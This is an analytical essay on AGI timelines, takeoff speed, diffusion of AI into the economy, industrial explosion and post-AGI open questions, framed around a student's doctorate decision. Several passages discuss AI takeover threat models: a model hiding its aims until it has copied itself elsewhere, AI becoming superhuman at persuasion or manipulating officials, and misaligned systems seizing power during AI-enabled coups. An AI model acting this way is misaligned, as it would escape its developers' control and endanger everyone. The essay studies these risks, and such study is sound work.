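AI already does part of the research, so it is possible to look for signs that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong it has to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in chips or staff. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better software) > 1

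The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. When r is 1, progress sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, which means each point must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

The actual increase appears to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

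This is an average over more than a year, however, and the gain from each point is probably rising. In surveys cited by Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later, four times as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, but that would explain the increase only if their overestimates had grown much larger. The calculation also depends on r. If r were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 7.5% for each point, and the loop would already be above it. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, describes the calibration as "very loose" and says that it cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

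AI companies are using AI much more in their research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on these agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. These figures measure the resources going into research, and there is less evidence on the results. However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of research decisions, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the company's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

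AI agents working alone have done less well. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*). People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, so $10,000 would pay for about 4%. Six AI models started from a recent record, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. Most of the easy improvements had already been found, so the contest is a fairly good test of what happens late in a takeoff. But METR published the results in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and next year's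 agents might find harder improvements that this year's cannot.

The most important recent evidence is METR's finding in November that the pace of AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled. That alone doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's chips and staff also grew, and a loop that can't sustain itself can raise the pace a great deal before it fades. Still, the doubling would have surprised most forecasters a year earlier. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines chips with software efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. If the doubling is real and lasts, those odds look too low.

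This evidence makes a gap of decades between AGI and superintelligence hard to defend, unless AI research hits a bottleneck that has not yet appeared. The evidence is much weaker on whether the gap will be one year or six, because that depends on how fast AI improves when it does all the research, which nobody has observed.

### Why early AGI and a fast takeoff go together

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AGI comes later.

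One is that the feedback loops run at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the fastest one first. If AI can do all of AI research by the end of 2027, better software will probably drive the intelligence explosion, with chips and factories much as they are now. If automating the research takes until 2045, it may be because better software alone was not enough and progress had to wait for more and better chips. The takeoff would then also depend on the slower loops.

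The other reason is that if each improvement in AI takes more work, AGI arrives later and the improvements beyond it also take longer. In the formula, r is lower when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. With a lower r, people get less software growth from a given increase in effort before AGI, and every doubling after the first takes longer once AI takes over the work.

Forethought describes three scenarios in which the speed of takeoff depends on when AI research is automated. If this happens by 2027, capabilities increase rapidly, and there is little time to use AI that people still control before superintelligence arrives. If it happens by 2035, takeoff would probably be slower. If it happens by 2045, takeoff would probably be slower again, and people might have substantial amounts of human-level AI labour to help them during it. Forethought calls this a rough research note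 and doesn't estimate how many years takeoff would last in any of the scenarios.

A fast takeoff could still follow a late AGI if something other than difficult research caused the delay. Governments might hold back AI research until 2040 and then let it resume, or researchers might lack a single idea that somebody finds in 2038. In both cases companies could have far more chips than they do now. If the world's AI compute grew by only 30% a year, there would be about 14 times as much in 2038 as in 2028, and companies could run many automated researchers from the start. The extra chips would matter less if AGI had come late because it needs much more compute to run. So the student can't infer a slow takeoff from a late date without some idea of what caused the delay, though difficult research seems a more likely cause than a single missing idea.

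If the link holds, the scenario with the least time before AGI probably also has the least time after it. Suppose the student will finish the doctorate in 2033 and considers two futures equally likely. In one, AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2029, four years before the doctorate ends. In the other, AGI arrives in 2038 and superintelligence in 2046, which gives the student 13 years to use the doctorate, eight of them after AGI. Averaging the two puts AGI in 2033, just as the student finishes, with four and a half years left before superintelligence, which matches neither future.

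## How long it could take for AGI to change the world

Even if superintelligence follows AGI within a year, hospitals, courts and factories could take much longer to change. A company can copy a new model onto its servers in an afternoon, but a power station takes years to build and a law can take years to pass. This delay could support the second premise, because many decisions about AI come up only when an institution starts to use it. Legislators are unlikely to settle who pays for AI surgeons' mistakes before any hospital uses them. If AGI arrives in 2032 and hospitals adopt it in 2040, the student would have seven years after the doctorate to work on that question.

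### The diffusion gap

The diffusion gap is the time between when AI can do a large share of jobs and when it does them. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, estimates its length in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026). He measures it from AGI, which he defines as the point when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, to the point when AI does half of them. He also estimates how long after AGI three other changes would happen.

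| Time from AGI until | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no estimate |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
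| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that to about ten years for AGI because AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure he considers. AGI could take even less time because it could do the work that firms adopting computers had to hire IT staff and security experts to do, and could plan the training of employees. Regulation could slow adoption, and it accounts for almost all the probability he puts on more than ten years.

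He gives no 75% figure for the diffusion gap because by that point other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete. He expects AI to surpass human geniuses about four years after AGI, when AI would probably still be doing less than half of knowledge work. By the time the slowest firms were ready to adopt AGI, superintelligence might have changed the economy so much that those firms and their jobs no longer existed. So even if some industries would take 30 years to adopt AGI, the student can't count on having that long.

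The last row of the table matters most for the doctorate. If AGI arrives in 2032, Alexander's estimate implies a one in four chance that the point of no return comes before 2035, within about two years of the student finishing, and an even chance that it comes after 2042. He calls the estimate "hand-wavey". It covers only the loss of control to AI, so people could settle other questions, such as which country dominates, sooner or later. All four estimates assume that no international agreement pauses AI research.

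### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly but slowly. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limits: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, deciding to adopt them, and making wider changes to organisations and laws. Because they think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deployment, they expect slow effects even if research on AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast.

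Electrification shows why adoption by firms can take so long. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around production lines, and they then had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers. Firms could face similar problems with AI. Much of the knowledge in a firm is not written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

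Superintelligence could greatly shorten this delay. It could interview the staff, plan the reorganisation and test the plan in a simulation before anyone moved a machine. It could also run new firms designed around AI from the start. Some delay would remain, because owners would have to agree to the changes and the new firms would have to win customers from the old ones.

Law and licensing also cause delays. Regulators require testing in areas such as medicine partly because AI can fail in ways that developers miss. The health software company Epic sold a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which would happen after the doctor suspected sepsis. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance and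 political opposition as further obstacles, and argues that people are too quick to assume competition will overcome them.

Alexander thinks regulation is a smaller obstacle. He points out that it delayed even Waymo, the self-driving car company, by only about five years. AI also needs no government approval for many jobs, and success in those could persuade regulators to allow it in others.

A superintelligent system could gather safety evidence faster and draft better rules, but a legal requirement lasts until someone with authority changes it. Unless the system could persuade or overpower the people with that authority, the resulting delay would last as long as they wanted. This delay is especially relevant to a student interested in policy, who could influence how long it lasts and what governments do in the meantime.

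Experiments on people and other living things also take time. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however intelligent its designers are. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn from people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy, because societies won't allow researchers to expand such experiments quickly. Superintelligence could run more trials at once and choose better drugs, so that fewer trials failed. But it could remove the delay only if its simulations became accurate enough for regulators to accept them in place of trials.

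Critics, including Alexander, asked why Narayanan and Kapoor had written so little about AI that improves itself. They replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a better technical design cannot overcome bottlenecks outside the AI system. They gave the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although the cost is obvious. But they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

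The air traffic control example is good evidence that institutions can ignore a better technology for decades, but weaker evidence that they would ignore one that could design the replacement system, train the controllers and answer the regulator's questions. The footnote's concession also matters more now that METR has found a faster pace of development at Anthropic, although that finding is far from showing that AI can improve itself without people.

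### How widely people use AI

A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new AI system almost at once, but people need time to change how they work. In their reply to critics in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look at how many people actually use a system, for how long and for what.

In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors reported using AI, but that included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. A doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision, so even this use is a long way from AI doing the doctor's job.

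Software is a good place to look for faster effects because AI is already good at coding and a company can distribute a new program at almost no cost. But in their original April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI's effect on real software engineering was modest, though hard to measure. AI companies have since come to rely much more on coding agents.

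Their reply to critics suggests that one reason for small effects is that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it back. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and get people to use it. But an AGI could take over the deciding and checking, so those two bottlenecks may disappear just when the diffusion gap begins. It could not as easily give people more time to try new programs.

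Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI is spreading compared with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of its first mass-market release. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their 2025 reply, they add that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after OpenAI released them. Alexander's comparison relies partly on revenue, which has grown faster at AI companies than it did at computer companies at the same stage.

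None of these figures measures the diffusion gap, which begins only when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and most date from 2024 or 2025. Still, they make a gap of only a few months look unlikely, because AI would have to spread through firms far faster than it has so far, even in industries where it is already useful.

### The industrial explosion

Physical production could also accelerate, in which case AI's effects might not take decades. New factories are of limited use without more people to work in them. But if AI could control robots, and the robots could build more robots and factories, output could keep growing without more workers. Researchers call this an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then self-replicating machines take over, and eventually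 factories assemble products atom by atom.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy without human workers could grow. It uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and assumes that AI and robots could do all the work, with no other new technology and no superintelligence. If such an economy reinvested everything it made, its output would double about once a year. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. Today the United States consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

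Growth would be slower in the first few years, because there are few robots now and a shortage of the machine tools needed to make more. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* attributes this to the small share of the present economy that makes capital goods such as machinery, which has to expand before everything else can grow quickly. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If this began with AGI in 2032, electricity generation would first double in about 2036, three years after the student finishes the doctorate, and again in about 2038.

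Robots might not be the main obstacle. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At that rate of return, investors would pay whatever they had to for parts and machine tools. He thinks factories might even employ more people for a while, because existing plants would run at full capacity to meet demand.

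Superintelligence could make all of this faster, but construction time would limit how much. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* models the delay between producing a piece of equipment and putting it to use. If capital would grow at rate r with no delay, and the delay is τ years, then the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gτ)

Suppose an economy would double every year if factories could be built instantly. If each factory takes a year to build, the economy doubles about every 19 months instead. If superintelligence then made production ten times more efficient but factories still took a year to build, the economy would double about every five and a half months, which is only about 3.4 times as fast. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for output that doubles every week, which would require much shorter construction times. For output to double weekly when factories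 take a year to build, the growth rate the economy would have with instant construction must be 2^52, or about 4.5 quadrillion, times the weekly-doubling growth rate.

Electricity could remain a constraint for longer than robots because power generation is already a large industry that needs a lot of equipment. Superintelligence could design better power stations and direct robots to build them, but someone would still have to approve the sites. Binder thinks cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown to several times its size. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would depend on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and at today's costs its output would double about every two years instead of every year.

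According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year. If companies could run 270 million AIs on one year's chips, they could run about 540 million on the next year's. If each one did a knowledge worker's job, a shortage of chips would probably not delay adoption by more than a few years. Superintelligence could shorten that delay by getting more work out of existing chips.

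Most economists expect nothing like an industrial explosion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists considered a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, including AI as capable as good chief executives and robots that can do every task in an autonomous factory. They gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. Even if it happened, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by only about 3.5% a year, fast enough to double in 20 years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic, includes an extreme scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, but describes this as well beyond most economists' estimates.

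Binder complains that economists usually avoid the question by assuming that AI will not become so capable. The economists in the survey were told to assume that it would, so this criticism doesn't apply to them. Part of the disagreement may be about measurement. Binder counts physical output rather than GDP, because prices would collapse if machines could make almost everything. GDP might then grow much more slowly than the number of factories. But it is hard to see how growth would stay at 3.5% until 2050 if robots could run every factory, unless governments restricted the robots or people didn't want to build many of them.

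Binder's estimate is more useful as a limit on what is physically possible than as a forecast of what owners and governments will choose. He accepts that regulation would slow the expansion but doubts that it would prevent it. If one US state banned the robots, investors could build in a neighboring state, and if the whole country banned them, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Local courts and hospitals would face less pressure from this kind of competition, so AI could transform manufacturing long before it replaced judges and nurses.

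He also calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting when an industrial explosion will happen, but those few years could be most of the time the student has to use the doctorate.

### Slowing down on purpose

Governments and companies could also delay the change deliberately. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan also requires AI companies to be more open and spreads power across more companies and countries.

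Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the agreement would work without either country trusting the other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones, relying mostly on sales records and the difficulty of hiding large data centres. The chips would go into data centres that both sides could inspect. The two governments would then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers would use AI systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

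The delay could not last indefinitely. The plan assumes that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of the chips, and a secret project might use those to build dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also let developers train such AI on less equipment. And the agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. New START, between the United States and Russia, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026.

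Even under Plan A, Alexander describes the economy growing by tens or hundreds of per cent a year, with AI able to do most white-collar jobs. The student would finish the doctorate about seven years before superintelligence, but might spend those years in an economy very different from the one they had trained for. Some of the most important work, such as checking that both countries obeyed the agreement, would hardly exist before the agreement was signed.

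Plan A may not happen. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years, much longer than Plan A lasts, though it might not be necessary to use all of it. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said he expects superintelligence before 2030 if nobody slows down, which would leave even less time to negotiate. He also thought the scenario should have included more serious domestic regulation before the deal with China, which now seems to him more politically realistic.

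A smaller delay might be easier to achieve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an effort to gain "an extra year or two". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2034, a two-year delay would give the student three years after the doctorate instead of one. If it would otherwise arrive in 2046, the same delay would make little difference to the choice.

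Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition to give governments the power to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. But the US government has refused to slow development. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Without government support, any company that slowed down would have to worry about competitors that didn't.

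A serious accident or a new government could quickly change that position. For now, the student should treat a long deliberate delay as one possibility among several and not make the doctorate depend on it.

### Acting before the economy changes

The slow spread of AI through the economy keeps decisions open only if the people who control the best systems also have to wait, and they might not. A system that could break into computer networks or manipulate officials could work through existing equipment and people, without robots, a medical licence or a reorganised factory. Alexander thinks the easiest route to the point of no return is for AI to become superhuman at persuasion, which could happen before AI has spread widely.

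*AI as Normal Technology* does little to answer this objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis on the grounds that its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics need separate study. An army that wants a new weapon can often ignore the licensing rules and commercial doubts that slow AI in hospitals and offices. Slow adoption in the civilian economy is therefore weak evidence that military adoption will be as slow.

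The industrial explosion could also give one country a decisive lead after several fairly slow years. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If a country with a quarter of the world's output began doubling it every year while everyone else's stayed the same, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined after about 19 months. The leader might not be the country that built AGI first. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments could reach industrial dominance first even if they lose the race to AGI.

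Whoever held the best AI systems would still face some limits. Their data centres would depend on electricity, replacement chips and staff, which a government could cut off if it acted in time. Rivals with similar systems could detect or block an attack. But these limits might not stop a small group from seizing power if one company or country had a large lead and the rest of the world was waiting for AI's effects to show up in the economic statistics.

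The time that slow diffusion gives the student therefore depends on what they want to work on. If hospitals adopt AI slowly, governments could still be deciding in 2040 how doctors may use it, so a doctorate finished in 2033 would be early enough. But control of an AI that could disable another country's defences might be settled within months of someone building it, even if most hospitals had not yet changed.

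## What would still be undecided after AGI

The slow spread of AI would leave some old decisions open, and AGI would also create new ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that there would be a long series of decisions that are hard to reverse, on subjects from biological weapons to the ownership of asteroids. They reject the view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment because AI would solve all the other problems if alignment succeeded and take over if it failed.

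### A century of progress in a decade

Their argument begins with the amount of research the world does. If T is the level of technology and R is research effort, they assume that technology improves each year at a rate proportional to

R^0.75 / T^2.4

The 0.75 reflects researchers duplicating each other's work, and the 2.4 reflects ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. In this model, the current growth in research effort of about 4% a year keeps technology improving by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4), or about 3.5-fold in a century. To achieve the same improvement in ten years, research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold, nearly doubling every year.

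AI could supply far more than that. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the total work AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year models became about ten times cheaper to run and companies had about 2.5 times as many chips to run them on. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing once AI matches the world's human researchers, better AI does not speed up AI research, and the other trends slow by about 30%. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, which gives more than 300 years of progress. So the argument doesn't depend on the feedback loop in AI software, and could hold even if superintelligence took a long time to arrive.

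The main reason for doubt is again that research needs experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by supposing that research effort would have to grow 10,000-fold, and ten million is still far more than that. But this allowance is a judgement, and it would be far too small if thinking could hardly replace experiments. They also point out that fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine, because the average across all fields is what counts. But that average could be a poor guide to the number of decisions, since a century of progress in mathematics would probably give governments less to argue about than nuclear weapons and the contraceptive pill did.

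"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates what a century of change in a decade might be like by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course.

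If important decisions arise in proportion to technological progress, more of them would come in the years after AGI than in the years before it. If AGI arrived in 2032, the period from late 2026 until then would bring about six years' worth of decisions at the usual pace. A decade of progress at ten times that pace would bring a hundred years' worth. Even if superintelligence settled everything in 2034, the two years after AGI would bring twenty years' worth.

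The figure for 2034, however, depends heavily on how soon more research effort produces new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this could take a few years, and a two-year delay would remove nearly all of the extra decisions. The count also treats every decision as equally important. 80,000 Hours expects the most pivotal moments to come when someone first deploys systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures, which could happen in a short period soon after AGI.

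People might also make these decisions badly, because they would not speed up along with the technology. If technology advanced ten times faster, it would be as if the last century's inventions had arrived in the same years but everyone had been awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. When Pfizer's COVID vaccine was ready for review, US rules required 15 days' public notice before the advisory committee could meet. At that faster pace, as much would change in those 15 days as now changes in five months. AI advisers could explain the options within minutes, but legislators would still have to understand them, agree and vote.

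### The main open questions

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of the future on a scale from painless extinction today to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and cooperates fully. They call a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it changes the future's expected value by at least 0.1% of that scale. This threshold is low, so their list is long and its items differ greatly in importance.

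After an AI takeover, people would have no say in any of these questions. Forethought notes that the AI systems would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. They would then decide what to do with the world's wealth and with space.

The table covers the main questions, assuming AGI arrives in 2032. Superintelligence follows in 2034 in the fast case and in 2045 in the slow one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give almost no such dates, so these are rough inferences.

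| Open question | What decides it | When it could close: fast takeoff | When it could close: slow takeoff | Can it wait for help from capable AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people keep control of AI? | Whether developers can align or contain AI before it can overpower people | By about 2034 | Late 2030s to 2045 | No, though weaker AI can help with the research |
| Does a small group use AI to seize power? | Who commands automated forces, and which orders AI refuses | 2032 to 2034, or earlier | Around 2040, as armies and police come to need fewer people | No |
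| Does someone release an engineered pandemic? | Whether defences are ready before pathogens become easy to make | No single date; the danger is greatest until defences are ready | The same, over a longer period | Partly; stockpiles and buildings take time |
| Do great powers go to war? | Whether a country fears a first strike or a permanent loss of position | Greatest danger from 2032 to 2034 | Repeated dangers into the 2040s | Partly; some agreements have to come early |
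| Who gets the wealth? | Who owns capital, and whether governments can tax it | Mid-2030s, if owners gain political control | 2040s or later | Mostly, if governments keep the power to tax |
| What rights do AI systems have? | Courts, legislatures and the companies that train AI | First precedents by 2034 | 2030s to 2050s | The philosophy can; temporary rules can't |
| Who owns space? | Treaties, or whoever gets there first | Late 2030s or 2040s | After 2050 | Yes, if a temporary ban holds |
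| Which values do people pass on? | Who holds power, how they train AI, and competition | At once after a seizure of power, otherwise over decades | Over decades | Mostly, if power stays divided |

### Control of AI and of governments

An AI company can now withdraw a faulty model, but it might not be able to withdraw one that hid its aims until it had copied itself elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that people's failure to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. People have to solve the problem of controlling AI before an aligned superintelligence exists, so they can't rely on one to solve it.

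If people keep control of AI, a few of them might use it to take over, even if they start outside government. An employee could hide instructions in a military AI while a company was building it, or a foreign power could break in later. A cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it, whereas one on an ordinary army might disable its computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than the danger of AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some power.

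In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, one participant argued that people who attempt a coup with AI would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it.

Part of the answer may depend on the documents AI companies are now writing about how their systems should behave. Such a document could specify whether an AI should obey a president's order that might conflict with the constitution, and how sure of the conflict it must be before it refuses. If the same rules later govern military systems, a rule written in 2029 could stop a coup in 2034 by making those systems refuse to take part. The student could help write that rule in the policy job, but in the fast case the doctorate would probably end too late for that.

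### Pandemics and war

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of all Europeans. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an engineered disease could spread faster, stay hidden for longer and kill nearly everyone it infected. AI could reduce the skill and money needed to make such a disease, but it could also help to design vaccines and detect outbreaks. Much of the defence is physical, such as stockpiles of protective equipment or lamps that kill airborne germs with far-ultraviolet light, and someone has to make and install it before an attack.

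Unlike the question of a coup, this one isn't settled on a single day. Each year brings some risk until the defences are good enough, so a country that gets through 2034 still faces the risk in 2035. Someone who can reduce the yearly risk therefore has useful work for as long as the danger lasts, whether takeoff is fast or slow.

War could start because one country expects to fall behind. If a nuclear power developed a missile defence that worked reliably, it could strike first without fear of retaliation, so a rival might attack before the defence was ready. China or the United States might attack if it thought the other was about to gain an overwhelming lead. In a fast takeoff, these fears would come all at once. A slow takeoff would give diplomats longer to respond, but the balance of power could also shift several times.

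New weapons could be hard to detect as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one armed drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. They mistakenly halve the volume of each drone, but eight billion would still just fit. They add that drone swarms currently cost much less to build than to defend against. An industrial explosion could also produce far more nuclear weapons, which would greatly increase the risk of nuclear winter.

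### Wealth, AI rights and space

If AI and robots do most of the work, most income will go to people who own capital and land, unless governments redistribute it. A hundred years of technological progress at last century's rate would raise average incomes to about 2.7 times their present level, and robot labour could raise them much further. Owners would have little economic reason to share their income, even though there would be plenty to share.

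A small lead could also grow. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the size of an economy at time t is e^(t²), so its growth rate keeps rising. A country one unit of time ahead of another on this path has an economy e^(2t+1) times as large, which is 2.7 times at the start, 20 times after one unit and almost 150 times after two. With steady exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same.

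A government can revise its tax laws every year, so the distribution of wealth could stay undecided long after superintelligence arrives, unless the owners of the AI became powerful enough to stop anyone from taxing them. The student could therefore leave the choice of tax rates until the 2030s or later, as long as governments kept their power over the owners throughout.

Courts may soon face practical questions about the status of AI systems, such as who pays when an AI agent causes harm. The moral questions are harder, because nobody knows what makes a being conscious. If AI systems do have interests that matter, they might need the right to own property, sign contracts or refuse a task. Giving them votes would be a problem, because "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

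Companies could influence whether people believe AI is conscious before any parliament discusses the question. Customers want companions that seem to have feelings, so some companies will probably build AI that acts as if it does. Others have a reason to train their systems to deny that they are conscious, or to prefer serving people. This also makes it harder to leave the question to AI, because a system trained to deny its own consciousness is a poor source on whether AI is conscious, however capable it is otherwise. A fast takeoff could create billions of AI workers, and an industry that relied on them, before people had agreed on an answer.

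Rights for AI would affect other questions on the list. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that systems with legal ways to pursue their goals might have less reason to deceive people or seize power. But rights to money and property would give them more power from the start. Someone who worked only on AI welfare or only on preventing a takeover could easily make the other problem worse.

Claims on space could become urgent soon after an industrial explosion, even though they look like the most distant question. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the Sun produces enough energy in less than a minute to send ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light. If settled star systems are easy to defend, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. The ease of defense is less certain than the supply of energy, because nobody has experience of war between stars.

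The rules could come much earlier. The last major space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new agreements by around 2027, based mostly on correspondence with senior international civil servants. If they were right, governments could set a precedent on asteroid mining before the student began the doctorate.

### Which values people pass on

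On Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal ruling power could impose its own values, or competition could gradually make the values that spread best the most common. The first could happen within months of a coup, while the second has no obvious date and no single decision would settle it.

Competition could change values even if everyone wanted to keep the old ones. A company that lets AI make its decisions might earn more than one that consults its staff, and a country with few ethical rules might grow faster than its neighbours. Each could push its rivals to follow, until people had handed over most of what they once decided themselves. Stopping this would take agreements between competitors that began before one side gained too much from the change.

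MacAskill argues that people could keep values from changing by choosing their own preferences and those of new minds. A reader of Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* replied that such technology would make values less stable, because people could change them more easily. Either outcome seems possible. Someone unsure of their beliefs, for example, might try out one set of values after another.

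### If AGI takes decades

In the same post, MacAskill put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three, so it may well take longer. Several of the questions would matter even then. AI already helps biologists and armies, and governments use it to watch their citizens. A few companies control the leading models and most of the chips that run them. Each of these trends could continue for 30 years without AGI, and competition could still reward the companies and countries that take the most risks.

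Weaker AI could also settle some questions early. If surveillance made a government almost impossible to remove by 2045, AGI in 2055 would arrive in a country where much was already decided. Other questions depend much more on AGI. Without it, settling other stars probably remains far off, and workers keep enough bargaining power to claim part of the wealth. So expertise in biosecurity or the concentration of power would help the student over a wider range of dates than expertise in who should own the stars.

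### Leaving later questions to people with better AI

Someone could accept all of this and still think the student should leave the later questions to others, because people in 2035 will understand them better. An aligned superintelligence would probably solve them better than anyone working today, and the answers won't matter if superintelligence is misaligned.

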